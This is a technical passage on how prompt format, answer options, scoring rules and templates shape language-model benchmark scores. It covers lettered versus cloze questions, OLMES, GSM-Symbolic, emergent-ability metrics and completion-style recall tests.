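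Their detailed results suggest that this is mostly true of weaker models. Mistral-Small-24B-Base scored 25.2% on lettered HellaSwag without examples, which is chance. It scored 74.6% with one example and 82.0% with ten, less than a point below its cloze score. Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 29.2% to 84.5% with a single example, passing its cloze score of 76.4%. These models could evidently compare the endings and match them to letters, but without an example they had no sign that they were supposed to. The lettered HellaSwag prompt in this study consists of the word "Context:", the passage, four lettered endings and the word "Completion:", with no request to choose one.

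Llama-3.2-1B, by contrast, stayed at chance on lettered HellaSwag even with ten examples. On ARC-Easy, its lettered score fell from 67.4% with no examples to 37.9% with ten, while its cloze score rose from 55.0% to 70.0%. The better form for this model on ARC-Easy is therefore lettered without examples and cloze with ten.

The large gaps in favour of letters are also partly due to the prompt. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 85.9% with letters and 31.1% in cloze form, where the prompt was only the question followed by an option. Adding one solved example raised the cloze score to 70.8% and narrowed the gap from 55 points to 14.

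### A format selector that may see the answer

Lee and colleagues then tried choosing the form separately for each question. They trained a selector, a small language model that predicts from a question which form will suit the model under test. To create its training data, they ran the tested model on practice questions in both forms. They generally labelled a question with the form that led to the right answer if only one did. If both did, they used the form in which the model was clearly more confident. They left out questions where neither worked.

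Selection raised the average score by 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA compared with using the better single form for each benchmark. On the other benchmarks, the change was between −1.2 and +0.7 points. Lee and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence of ability that a fixed format had hidden.

This interpretation has a serious problem. The paper describes the selector's input as including the question, its options and the index of the correct answer. That description covers both training and evaluation, and the paper doesn't mention withholding the index for test questions. If the selector had the index at test time, it could raise the scores without any gain in the tested model's knowledge.

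To see how, take a model that answers A to every lettered question on PIQA, which has two options. It is right about half the time. A selector that can see the correct answer only has to learn to use the lettered form when the answer is A and the cloze form when it is B. The model then gets every A question right, plus its usual cloze share of the rest:

expected score = lettered accuracy + (1 − lettered accuracy) × cloze accuracy

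The formula assumes that the model's cloze accuracy is the same for both groups of questions. It gives values close to the published results for three of the models, though the paper doesn't make this calculation.

| Model and task | Lettered | Cloze | Expected | Reported with selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, PIQA | 49.1 | 76.7 | 88.1 | 88.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, HellaSwag | 25.1 | 62.7 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
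| Llama 3.1 8B, PIQA | 51.6 | 81.2 | 90.9 | 91.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HellaSwag | 25.2 | 78.5 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| Mistral Nemo Base, PIQA | 50.5 | 82.2 | 91.2 | 89.5 |
| Mistral Nemo Base, HellaSwag | 25.2 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 84.3 |

Many of the models probably gave the same letter almost every time. Eight of the 22 scored between 25.1% and 25.3% on lettered HellaSwag. Independent guessing on its 10,042 questions would normally spread their scores more widely.

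WinoGrande, which also has two options, is an even clearer case. Qwen3-0.6B scored 49.8% with letters and 52.5% in cloze form, so it showed almost no ability in either format. With the selector it scored 81.2%. Two independent random guesses per question would score about 75% if someone with the answer key chose which guess to count.

Lee and colleagues also trained a selector on the majority vote of three models and used it on other models. With this selector, Qwen3-0.6B-Base dropped to 40.0% on WinoGrande, well below chance. A selector with no information about the answers would be unlikely to lower accuracy that much, but one that had learned to exploit a preference for a particular letter could easily do so on a model with a different preference.

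Even if the selector never saw the test answers, it may have learned to solve the questions itself, since it trained on the same benchmarks. The gains would then still not reflect the tested model's ability. On SocialIQA, the one benchmark kept out of the selector's training, the average gain was 0.07 points. Running the selector again without the index would settle this. Until then, the comparison of the two forms is useful evidence, but the selector's gains shouldn't count as hidden ability.

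### Reporting the higher of the two scores

OLMES has a simpler rule, which is to run each model on each task in both lettered and cloze form and report the higher score. This allows weak and strong models to be compared in one table. With letters alone, 8 of the 15 models would score near chance on ARC-Challenge, while Llama3-70B would lose almost 25 points if only cloze were used. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later OLMo model, uses the OLMES suite to compare base models.

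One objection is that taking the higher of two scores favours noise. Suppose a model is equally accurate in both forms, and each measured score differs from the true value by a random error. The higher score will tend to be the one with the luckier error. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the average bonus is

standard error ÷ √π, or about 0.56 standard errors

For a model that gets about half the questions right, this comes to about 1.3 points on OpenBookQA, which has 500 questions, and 0.2 points on MMLU, which has 14,042. The actual bonus is probably smaller, because both forms use the same questions and their errors are likely correlated. It also disappears when one form scores much higher than the other, so the rule gives a small advantage only to models near the point where the lettered form starts to work. An evaluator can avoid the bonus by choosing the form on one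 set of questions and reporting the score on another.

The rule can also select a score that reflects bias rather than ability. Pythia-1B, the weakest of the 15 models, has an OLMES score of 56.8% on BoolQ, which comes from the lettered form. With only "yes" and "no" to choose from, a model can get such a score by leaning towards whichever answer is more common. Testing it in a second form gives its bias another chance to match the more common answer.

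A more basic objection is that the rule compares models on different tasks. On ARC-Challenge, OLMES reports 54.2% for Llama2-7B from the cloze form and 67.3% for Llama2-13B from the lettered form. The 13-point gap includes any gain the larger model gets from the lettered form. In published results with 25 examples, the gap between the two models is 6 points in the cloze form and 14 points in the lettered form.

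When OLMES compares one model's lettered score with another's cloze score, the winner would also lead if both models were scored in the winner's form. Suppose model X's lettered score beats model Y's cloze score. OLMES uses each model's higher score, so Y's lettered score can't exceed its cloze score, and X must also lead when both use letters. The same argument applies when the winner's score comes from the cloze form. The other form may still rank the two models in the opposite order.

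The size of a gap between models is harder to interpret. Llama3-8B scores 11 points higher than Llama2-13B with letters but less than one point higher in cloze form, so an equal improvement in the model can appear large or small depending on which side of the switch between formats it falls. OLMES already requires both runs, so publishing both scores would require no extra runs and would let readers compare models in either form.

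The rule also treats the higher score as the better measurement. Gu and colleagues describe lettered scores as more representative for models that can use the format. That is reasonable when the cloze form understates a model's knowledge, but showing the options can also raise a score for other reasons, including practice with the format.

### Preferences for a letter or position

A model that can match options to their letters, an ability called symbol binding, may still favor a particular letter or position in the list. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) describes this bias in models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, which sometimes pick a preferred letter instead of the correct option's letter. The paper attributes the bias to weak symbol binding.

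The effect of a letter preference on the score depends on the answer key. A model that knows 60% of the answers and writes A for everything else scores 70% if the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, the same as it would average by guessing randomly. If A is correct for 40% of the questions it doesn't know, it scores 76%. If its preference for A is strong enough to override answers it does know, it loses points on questions it could have answered correctly.

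Evaluators can remove the advantage a model gets from an uneven answer key by moving the correct answer through every position and averaging the results. Wiegreffe and colleagues did this with three sets of labels (A to D, 1 to 4, and Q, Z, R, X), which makes 12 prompts per question. A model that always gives the same letter then scores exactly 25%. The averaged score still includes the marks the model loses to its bias, so a low result may reflect poor binding as well as missing knowledge, and the colour-copying task helps to distinguish the two.

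### Answering from the options alone

Shuffling doesn't help if the options themselves give the answer away. One PIQA question is about how to clean rust stains off a bathtub. Both options use half a grapefruit, one with salt and the other with pepper. A reader who never saw the question might well choose salt.

*Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) tested language models on multiple-choice benchmarks with the questions removed and still found high accuracy. The models may have memorised the test questions, but prompts designed to detect memorisation did better than always giving the most common answer in only one case, and then barely. The paper also considers whether a model rates one option as likelier than the rest when each is considered alone, or guesses the missing question. Another possibility it considers is that the model compares the options, for instance by choosing the one even number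 when the other three are odd.

Models that write out their reasoning can make more use of the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without options. It defined reasoning models as those that always reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o3. The models with more than about 50 billion parameters generally scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning.

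Some of that gap comes from random guessing. To correct for it, Raman and colleagues assumed that a model would guess on every question it couldn't answer without options, so a free-answer accuracy of *F* becomes *F* + (1 − *F*)/*k* with *k* options. A model that gets 60% right without options should get 70% with four. If it gets 92%, they call the remaining 22 points exploitation. Nearly every model did better with options than this correction predicts. The strongest, o3, scored 77.3% without options, so guessing among four would raise its score to 83%, leaving at most 17 points for exploitation.

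A model may also work out an answer that is slightly off and then pick the nearest option. This explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. The model can also use other methods, such as substituting each option into an equation, which requires the skill of checking a solution rather than the separate skill of finding one.

The size of the gap is less certain than it appears because of how the researchers marked free answers. Their program accepts an answer only if it equals the key as a number or as a mathematical expression. It can reject a correct answer that is worded differently, and it rejects one with too many decimal places if the extra digits are wrong. Some of the apparent exploitation may therefore come from free answers being marked wrong because of their format.

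That weakness doesn't affect the results with the questions removed, where models only chose among options. Every reasoning model beat every non-reasoning model on this test, and the best, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above chance on average. The options alone revealed the most about the answers in ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA. On PIQA, all but one of the reasoning models got more than 80% right without seeing the question. Using the cloze form wouldn't fix this, since models usually give odd-sounding answers a low probability there too.

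Raman and colleagues also tested two common remedies. One is to offer more and harder wrong options, as MMLU-Pro does with ten options instead of MMLU's four. After adjustment for the number of options, most models exploited MMLU-Pro less than MMLU, but they still scored above chance without seeing the questions. Two Mistral models exploited MMLU-Pro more.

The other remedy is to replace the right answer with "none of the above" on some questions and a wrong answer on the rest. This removes some clues. With the questions hidden, it reduced the lead of reasoning models over the others from 12.6 points to 5.3. But it also introduced a bias, because the reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time when it was correct only 25% of the time. Their written reasoning suggests that they often treated the test as a trick question.

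Having the model reason about the question before it saw the options, then answer with only a letter once it saw them, worked better. Scores from this procedure predicted free-answer performance well. The procedure can't be used with models that always reason before they answer, because they can reason about the options after seeing them.

These findings make it harder to interpret the large advantage that strong models have with letters. Llama3-70B scores 25 points higher on ARC-Challenge with lettered options than in cloze form, and ARC is one of the benchmarks whose options contain the most clues to the answer. Part of the difference comes from knowledge that the cloze form fails to measure, and part may come from these clues. Running the same model on the options without the question would roughly indicate how much the clues could contribute.

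## Arithmetic generated from templates

Arithmetic questions are easy to mark without answer options because each has one exact answer that a program can calculate. A program can also write the questions by putting random numbers into a template, which is a fixed sentence or expression with slots. The template "{x} + {y} =" with numbers from 1 to 999 produces almost a million different sums, so evaluators can generate a new test whenever they want one.

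The difficulty is also easy to adjust by using longer numbers or more operations. Karki, Kamphuis and Frey (2025) found that large numbers are still hard for small models. On *EasyMath*, their handwritten test of everyday mathematics, the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B answered 88% of all questions correctly but only 48% of those with large numbers.

The same sum can reach the model in several forms:

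| Form | What the model receives | Which model it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Bare continuation | 48 + 76 = | Base models |
| Question and answer | Question: What is 48 + 76? Answer: | Base models, preferably after a solved example, and most instruction-tuned models |
| Instruction | Add 48 and 76. Reply with only the number. | Instruction-tuned models |

A base model will usually continue the first form with a number, because numbers usually follow an equals sign. Karki and colleagues used a simple question-and-answer form for the Pythia base models because these models only continue text.

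Even strong models can misjudge what kind of answer a number task requires. *ArabicNumBench* (Alhumud, Alhammadi and Khan, 2026) tested 71 models on reading numbers in Arabic text. Average accuracy was 29% without examples and 74% with three, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29% to 99%. Three examples can't have taught it to read numbers, so they probably showed it what kind of answer the test required.

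### Four options after an equals sign

A test for base models can combine the bare continuation with log-likelihood scoring of four numeric options, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. One such item is "(16 / 4) + 44 =", with the options 52, 53, 68 and 48.

The correct answer is 48, but a model can narrow the four options to two without calculating it. Dividing 16 by 4 gives less than 16, so the total must be below 60, which rules out 68. Every number in the expression is even, which suggests an even answer and so eliminates 53, though this is only a rule of thumb, since 12 / 4 is odd. A model that guesses between the two remaining options is right half the time, twice the official chance level.

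The options in other items reveal even more. For "59 + 45 =" with the options 100, 104, 98 and 92, only 104 ends in the right digit, so adding 9 and 5 is enough to find the answer. Checking the last digit also solves "(21 + 27) * (14 - 7) =" with the options 340, 336, 341 and 321.

Wrong options can also omit the answers that models are likely to reach by mistake. In "16 + 4 * 3 =", a model that works from left to right gets 60 instead of 28. If the options are 31, 23, 28 and 43, it can't choose 60 and may pick the right answer by luck. A better set would include 60, another number ending in 8 and another number close to 28.

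Models seem to get the rough size of an answer right more easily than its last digit. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, asked models to multiply long numbers without writing out any steps. The models often got the first digit right and the last digit wrong, even though the first digit depends on the whole calculation and the last depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Multiple-choice questions whose options are far apart in size are therefore a weak test of arithmetic.

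Having the model write the answer removes these clues and lowers the chance level almost to zero. On *EasyMath*, which has no options, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia solved 17% of the problems. The same score on a four-option test would look like a failure, because a model that knows nothing averages 25% there.

Grading written answers also produces false positives. The *EasyMath* program collects the mathematical expressions in a reply and gives credit if any of them matches the answer key. Karki and colleagues estimate that about 4% of replies with a wrong conclusion contain the right number by accident. Correcting for this lowers Llama-3.2-1B's score from 74.9% to 73.9%.

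### Continuing the worksheet

Training can improve a model's arithmetic score by teaching it to recognise that it should answer. Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) show this experimentally in *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*. They were training a version of Google's PaLM 2 to resist misleading arguments for false sums such as 2 + 2 = 5, and wanted to know how much the wording of a question mattered.

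They asked a language model to write many templates for addition problems, removed duplicates, and used PaLM 2-L to reject any that asked for something else. The surviving templates included the question "What is the sum of {x} and {y}? Z" and the statement "The result of {x} + {y} is Z." Early in training, the model responded to some prompts by writing more arithmetic problems.

As training went on, the model answered more often. Scores rose on sums with one, two and three digits, although the training problems had only one digit. Freeman and colleagues attribute the rise to the model getting better at recognising a request for an answer.

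They also tested each template with "What is the answer?" and "Answer=" added at the end. With this ending, scores followed the model's progress in training fairly closely. Without it, scores peaked at a lower level and then fell after about 1,000 training steps. Someone who had used only the shorter prompts could have concluded that the model had learned to add and then partly forgotten.

### Digit order, spacing and tokenisation

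People usually add long numbers from right to left, but a language model writes the answer from left to right. The first digit is hard to get right because it can depend on every digit of both numbers. For example, 256 + 743 is 999 and 256 + 744 is 1000, so changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer.

In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), Lee, Lee and colleagues trained a model with 10.6 million parameters from scratch on three-digit addition. The model never reached 100% accuracy when sums were written normally, as in 128+367=495. When the digits of the result were reversed, as in 128+367=594, its accuracy jumped from near zero to 100% once the training set was large enough. In reverse order, each new digit depends only on two digits of the question and any carry from the previous column.

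That comparison changed two things at once, because only the reversed sums had a dollar sign at each end, and the dollar signs help by themselves. Stronger evidence comes from *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), which put zeros in front of shorter numbers so that both versions had the same fixed length. The model still learned faster with reversed results.

However, the carrying explanation may be too simple. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), small models learning to add four numbers didn't master the digits in the order a person would, whether the result was written forwards or in reverse.

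Reversed digits are also a poor choice for testing most existing models, which were trained on numbers written in the normal order. The reversed format is the easiest for a new model to learn, but it could lower accuracy when Lee, Lee and colleagues gave pretrained models further training on sums.

A model may have a skill but be unable to use it at the point in the answer where it is needed. Gambardella and colleagues had Llama 2-13B multiply pairs of five-digit numbers and measured the probability it gave to the correct last digit, which takes only a one-digit multiplication to find. The average probability was 0.13, and it rose to 0.43 when they supplied all the earlier digits of the answer.

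Models also differ in how they split numbers into tokens. Some tokenizers give each digit its own token, while Llama 3's puts up to three digits in one. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from a review of the evidence that such choices affect how well models compare numbers, convert them between formats and handle individual digits. If a tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, 1234 becomes 123 and 4, while 12345 becomes 123 and 45. The token 123 then stands for 1,230 in the first number and 12,300 in the second.

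How a tokenizer splits numbers can affect the scoring as well as the calculation. The options for "59 + 45 =" include both two-digit and three-digit numbers. Unnormalised log-likelihood scoring tends to favour the shorter numbers when each digit is a separate token, but it doesn't have this bias with Llama 3's tokens.

When a prompt ends in "=", the options should also start with a space, because "=" is usually followed by a space and then the number. If the designer puts that space at the end of the prompt instead, some tokenizers will split the text in a way the model has rarely seen.

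### How exact match can create a jump

Scoring arithmetic answers by exact match can make steady progress look sudden. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists arithmetic among the abilities that appear only in models above a certain size. In the GPT-3 family, it places the threshold at 13 billion parameters for three-digit addition and subtraction, and at 175 billion for four and five digits.

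Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simple explanation. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and errors in different digits are independent, it gets all *L* digits right with probability

exact-match accuracy = *p*^*L*

For a five-digit answer, this gives:

| Accuracy per digit | Average number of wrong digits | Exact match |
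|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 60% | 2.0 | 8% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

Each row improves on the previous one by half a digit, but the exact-match score rises by 5 points at first and by 26 at the end.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested models from the GPT-3 family on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. For answers with four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as models got larger. Scoring the same outputs by the number of token changes needed to correct each answer showed smooth improvement instead. Adding test questions also revealed that small models had low but measurable accuracy. A model with 20% accuracy per digit would get only about one five-digit answer in 3,000 right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions, but templates make it easy to generate a larger test.

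Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is only an approximation. Gambardella and colleagues' result shows that digits aren't independent, since having the earlier digits right made the last one much easier. With 90% accuracy per digit on five-digit answers, exact match could range from 50%, if no answer had more than one wrong digit, to 90%, if every wrong answer had all five digits wrong.

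Researchers also disagree about what the smooth curves mean. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that counting wrong tokens gives answers credit for looking similar to the right one, and points out that exact-match accuracy still rises from below 10% to nearly 100% between the smaller models and the largest. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that some jumps remain under continuous measures.

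The survey's objection is fair as far as usefulness goes. Someone adding up an invoice needs the whole total to be right, and partial credit for correct digits can be misleading. An answer of 999 instead of 1000 is off by only one but has no correct digits, while 9124 instead of 1124 has three of four digits right but is off by 8,000.

Exact match alone can hide a lot of partial ability. In *Goat* (2023), GPT-4 scored almost zero by exact match on sums with very large numbers, although most of the digits in its wrong answers were often correct. Reporting the share of correct digits alongside exact match lets readers distinguish nearly correct answers from arbitrary numbers, without counting either as correct.

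### GSM-Symbolic and the practised question

A question's format can exaggerate a model's ability as well as hide it. A model that has practised a particular template heavily may do well on that template but badly on equivalent questions. Changing the numbers in the template isn't enough to rule this out.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built *GSM-Symbolic* to look for this problem. They turned 100 word problems from GSM8K into templates with variable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. This gave them 50 tests of 100 questions to compare with the originals. They ran 25 models and reported three main findings:

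- Scores varied between the 50 tests, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini.
- Models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Changing numbers hurt more than changing names.
- An irrelevant remark could lower accuracy drastically, by over 65% for Phi-3-mini. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days and five of them are rather small. Two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total.

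Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally. Critics have since found other explanations for much of the paper's evidence.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) explain in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that variation in scores between tests is normal. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 independent questions correctly, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points. The best and worst scores on 50 such tests would typically be about 18 points apart, more than Mirzadeh and colleagues found for either model.

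The new questions may also have been harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template only allows totals between 100 and 500, so it can't produce the original question, which has 62 toys. Models make more mistakes with larger numbers. Ivanova and colleagues measured how accuracy at plain addition falls with the number of digits and carries, then estimated how often a model would get all three operations in the template right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. The difference is 4.5 points, compared with the 5.9 points the model lost on GSM-Symbolic as a whole. For Llama3-8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. Because these estimates come from a single template, they show that the explanation is plausible but not how much of the overall drop it accounts for.

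In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) checked the whole dataset and confirmed that its numbers are larger than the originals. They reran 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows some templates to be harder than others. Only 8 models showed a significant change, and correcting for the size of the numbers left only 4 of those changes significant.

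A real loss of a few points is easy to miss with only 100 original questions, so a result that isn't significant doesn't prove that there was no drop. Nearly all the models moved in the same direction, but that could happen without a real drop. They all took the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be easier, every model would appear to get worse.

More informative is what happened when Długosz and colleagues changed the required form of the answer for the 8 affected models. In one condition, a model had to write a short Python function, and the computer did the arithmetic. The size of the numbers then stopped having a significant effect. The models' problems also turned out to differ:

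| Model | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | The drop remained with reworded examples and disappeared with code | Weak arithmetic |
| gemma-2b | The drop remained with simple rewording and disappeared when the examples listed the known quantities first | Trouble keeping track of quantities |
| gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B | The drop appeared only with the original prompt, and larger numbers had little or no effect | Practised patterns |
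| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy fell sharply with the new written formats, and many answers were empty | Trouble with an unfamiliar format |

These reasons are guesses based on the models' behaviour, and all the models are small and now old. Still, Mirzadeh and colleagues' explanation best fit the results for only two of the 20 models. For Llama-3-8B, the attempt to remove one format effect introduced another.

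*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) re-examined the effect of irrelevant remarks on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their questions with these remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks, and accuracy again fell steeply. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each remark could reasonably affect the answer. For instance, a note that an item cost €12 last month could affect it if the question doesn't make clear which price to use. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 remarks irrelevant, and on questions with those remarks the models lost at most about 2 points, which was indistinguishable from no loss.

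This suggests that many of the failures came from unclear questions. But the filter may also have made the test too easy, because other models can probably ignore a remark that one model readily identifies as irrelevant. This is less worrying because a second model used as a judge kept 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, and the results still showed no clear loss. Ambiguity doesn't excuse the kiwi mistake, though, since smaller kiwis still count toward the total.

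Later tests have built on the same templates. *LPDS* (2026) adds more names and objects to them and makes the questions harder without changing their logic. It keeps Mirzadeh and colleagues' number ranges, so larger numbers would also affect comparisons between its questions and the original GSM8K questions. Results from GSM-Ranges, a 2025 test that deliberately uses much larger numbers, showed that these can also lead a model to choose the wrong steps. According to Długosz and colleagues, having a computer do the calculation may therefore not be enough with numbers that large.

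### Holding out templates and number ranges

A better test changes one thing at a time. Some questions should use templates the model hasn't practised, with numbers in a familiar range. Others should use familiar templates with numbers outside that range. Here are two invented models:

| | Familiar template and range | New template, familiar range | Familiar template, larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
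| Model C | 95% | 93% | 40% |
| Model D | 95% | 50% | 90% |

Model C can handle new wordings but can't calculate with longer numbers, while model D can calculate but depends on familiar wording. If a test changed the wording and the numbers at once, as GSM-Symbolic partly did, the two models could get similar scores for opposite reasons.

Testing on new number ranges matters even for plain sums. The small models in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* were accurate on numbers of the same lengths as those in their training data but did badly on longer ones. They even struggled with a length that was missing from the middle of the training range. Testing them only on new sums of familiar lengths would have made it look as though they had learned a general method.

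The evaluator has to keep whole templates out of training, because training on one version of a template prepares a model for all the others. Researchers who train their own models can do this easily. Others rarely know what a model was trained on, so their safest option is to write new templates and keep them private. GSM-Symbolic's templates have been public since 2024, and newer models may have been trained on questions made from them.

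Choosing numbers at random doesn't spread questions evenly across levels of difficulty. If a program picks both numbers from 1 to 999, about 81% of the sums have two three-digit numbers, and only about one in 12,000 has two single digits. The average score therefore reflects almost nothing about performance on short sums. Drawing a fixed number of questions for each length and each number of carries solves this, and lets the evaluator report a separate score for each group.

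Scores for each template are useful for the same reason. An average of 80% could mean that a model gets every template right four times out of five, which suggests slips in calculation. It could also mean that the model always solves 80% of the templates and never solves the rest, which suggests that it misreads certain questions.

Separate scores also show how much evidence a test really contains. Questions from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so 5,000 questions from 100 templates are worth fewer than 5,000 unrelated ones. If *N* is the total number of questions, *m* the number per template and *ρ* the correlation between results within a template, the equivalent number of independent questions is

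*N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

With 50 questions per template and a correlation of 0.5 between questions from the same template, the 5,000 questions give about as much statistical precision as 196 independent ones. Generating another 5,000 from the same templates would raise this effective number only to about 198, while doubling the number of templates would double it.

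## Question answering from a passage or from memory

An arithmetic question contains everything a model needs to answer it. To answer a factual question, the model has to get the answer either from text in the prompt or from what it learned in training. Researchers call both abilities retrieval, although a model can be good at one and poor at the other. Evaluators can test each with a question or with a completion, which is a sentence that stops just before the answer:

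| Source of the answer | Question form | Completion form |
|---|---|---|
| A passage in the prompt | [Passage about Super Bowl 50] Which NFL team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50? | [Same passage] The NFL team that represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50 was the |
| Memory | What is the capital city of France? | The capital city of France is |

If a model can answer from memory which teams played in Super Bowl 50, a correct answer doesn't show that it found the answer in the passage. One way to check is to change a team's name in the passage and see whether the model's answer changes.

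### Why researchers rewrote questions as completions

Researchers who compare designs for small base models often use completion tests. Most language models are transformers, which can access every earlier token, so their memory use grows with the length of the text. Recurrent models avoid this growth by compressing earlier text into a fixed-size store, but they may lose details. Asking for a detail from a document is a natural test for this loss, as long as the model responds to the question by trying to answer it.

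Small base models often fail to answer direct questions. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024), which introduced a recurrent design called Based, reports that its models "struggle to answer questions when asked directly." They had at most 1.3 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 reword SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia passages so that they read more like ordinary text for the models to continue.

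Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024), in *Just read twice*, did the same for a larger suite of tests:

1. They gave Llama-3-70B a question and its answer, such as "Which team scored the final TD of the game?" and "Dallas", and asked for a statement with the answer at the end.
2. They kept only the statements that did end with the answer.
3. They deleted the answer and put the rest of the statement after the passage.
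4. They let the tested model write up to 48 tokens, or until it started a new line, and marked the reply correct if it contained the listed answer.

In two other tests in the suite, SWDE and FDA, the model must find a particular detail in a web page or a medical device report. Each prompt is the document followed by a label such as "Year:", which a base model can easily continue.

A completion prompt doesn't require the model to recognise a question, but it often has several sensible continuations. One SQuAD prompt ends "Martin Brecht referred to Luther's stand on the Jews as". The passage continues with "misguided agitation", while a model wrote "a very important and important part of the history of the German people." The prompt doesn't indicate that the answer should come from the passage. For the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Mamba, another recurrent design, 54.2% of SQuAD replies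 were irrelevant in this way. Its score of 39.9% therefore doesn't show how often it had lost the information.

### Reading the passage twice

Arora and colleagues also gave models the passage twice, so that the first reading could guide which details they kept from the second. This raised scores by an average of 11.0 points across 16 recurrent models and six tests.

Better use of a small memory may explain only part of the gain. A transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, which has no fixed-size memory, improved almost as much, from 47.8% to 57.8%. The longer prompt also began with the original question or the name of the required detail, which the shorter one left out, so part of the gain may come from telling the model what to look for. The share of irrelevant SQuAD replies from the 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba fell from 54.2% to 30.0%, which fits either explanation.

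Arora and colleagues argue that repetition does more than clarify the task, because on average it helped more than adding two solved examples. For the two largest Mamba models, though, the examples helped slightly more on SWDE. Putting the question before a single copy of the passage would separate the two effects.

Repetition made little difference on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with supporting documents. The largest Mamba model's score fell from 66.2% to 63.9%, while its score on DROP, which often requires counting or arithmetic, rose from 19.8% to 36.9%. Perhaps the models could already answer many of the trivia questions from memory and needed the documents less.

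### How the last few words change the result

Researchers still use these tests. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained a transformer and four models with fixed-size memory, each with about 340 million parameters. The transformer was clearly better than the others at extracting details from documents, but only slightly better on the rewritten questions.

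They then replaced each completion with the four words that come just before the answer in the passage. One TriviaQA passage says that the first films shown on a plane "were shown on this date in 1929". The usual prompt ends "The first inflight movie was shown on an internal flight in the USA in", while the new one would end "on this date in".

To rule out answers from memory, Lindqvist and Orvieto also edited some TriviaQA documents to contain a different answer and counted how often the models gave it. With the usual prompts, the transformer gave the new answer 16.4% of the time, and KDA, the strongest of the other designs, gave it 14.4% of the time. With the four-word prompts, the rates were 73.8% and 60.3%, so the gap grew from 2 points to 13.5.

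The higher scores partly reflect a narrower test. To continue "on this date in", a model only has to find the same words earlier in the text and copy what follows. The usual prompt also requires it to work out that "shown on an internal flight" refers to the sentence containing those words. The four-word prompt is better for measuring how much a design can store, but it provides little evidence of whether the model can answer a reader's question.

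*Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) also uses these tests and concludes that its models' ranking on SQuAD and FDA reflects their writing style as much as their retrieval. It relies mainly on needle-in-a-haystack tests instead, in which the model has to find a short item, such as a number, in a long text. But scores on these tests also depend on the prompt. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's version, KDA found 37.2% of the items with the standard prompt and 45.9% with a colon added to the end.

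### Exact match and token F1

The two traditional ways to score short answers automatically are exact match and token F1. Both first convert the reply and the answer key to lower case and remove punctuation and articles. Exact match then gives 1 if the reply is identical to a listed answer and 0 otherwise.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words, ignoring their order. ("Token" here means a word, not a piece of a word as in a model's tokenizer.) It combines precision, the share of the reply's words that are in the key, with recall, the share of the key's words that are in the reply:

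F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the key is "Ada Lovelace" and the model replies "It was Ada Lovelace, in 1843". The reply has six words, two of which are in the key, so precision is 2/6. Both words of the key appear in the reply, so recall is 1. F1 is therefore 0.5, while exact match is 0.

The table compares these measures with the simpler rule that Arora and colleagues used, which checks whether the reply contains the key.

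| Reply | Exact match | Token F1 | Contains the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| It was Ada Lovelace, in 1843 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Lovelace | 0 | 0.67 | No |
| Ada Smith | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| It was Charles Babbage, not Ada Lovelace | 0 | 0.44 | Yes |

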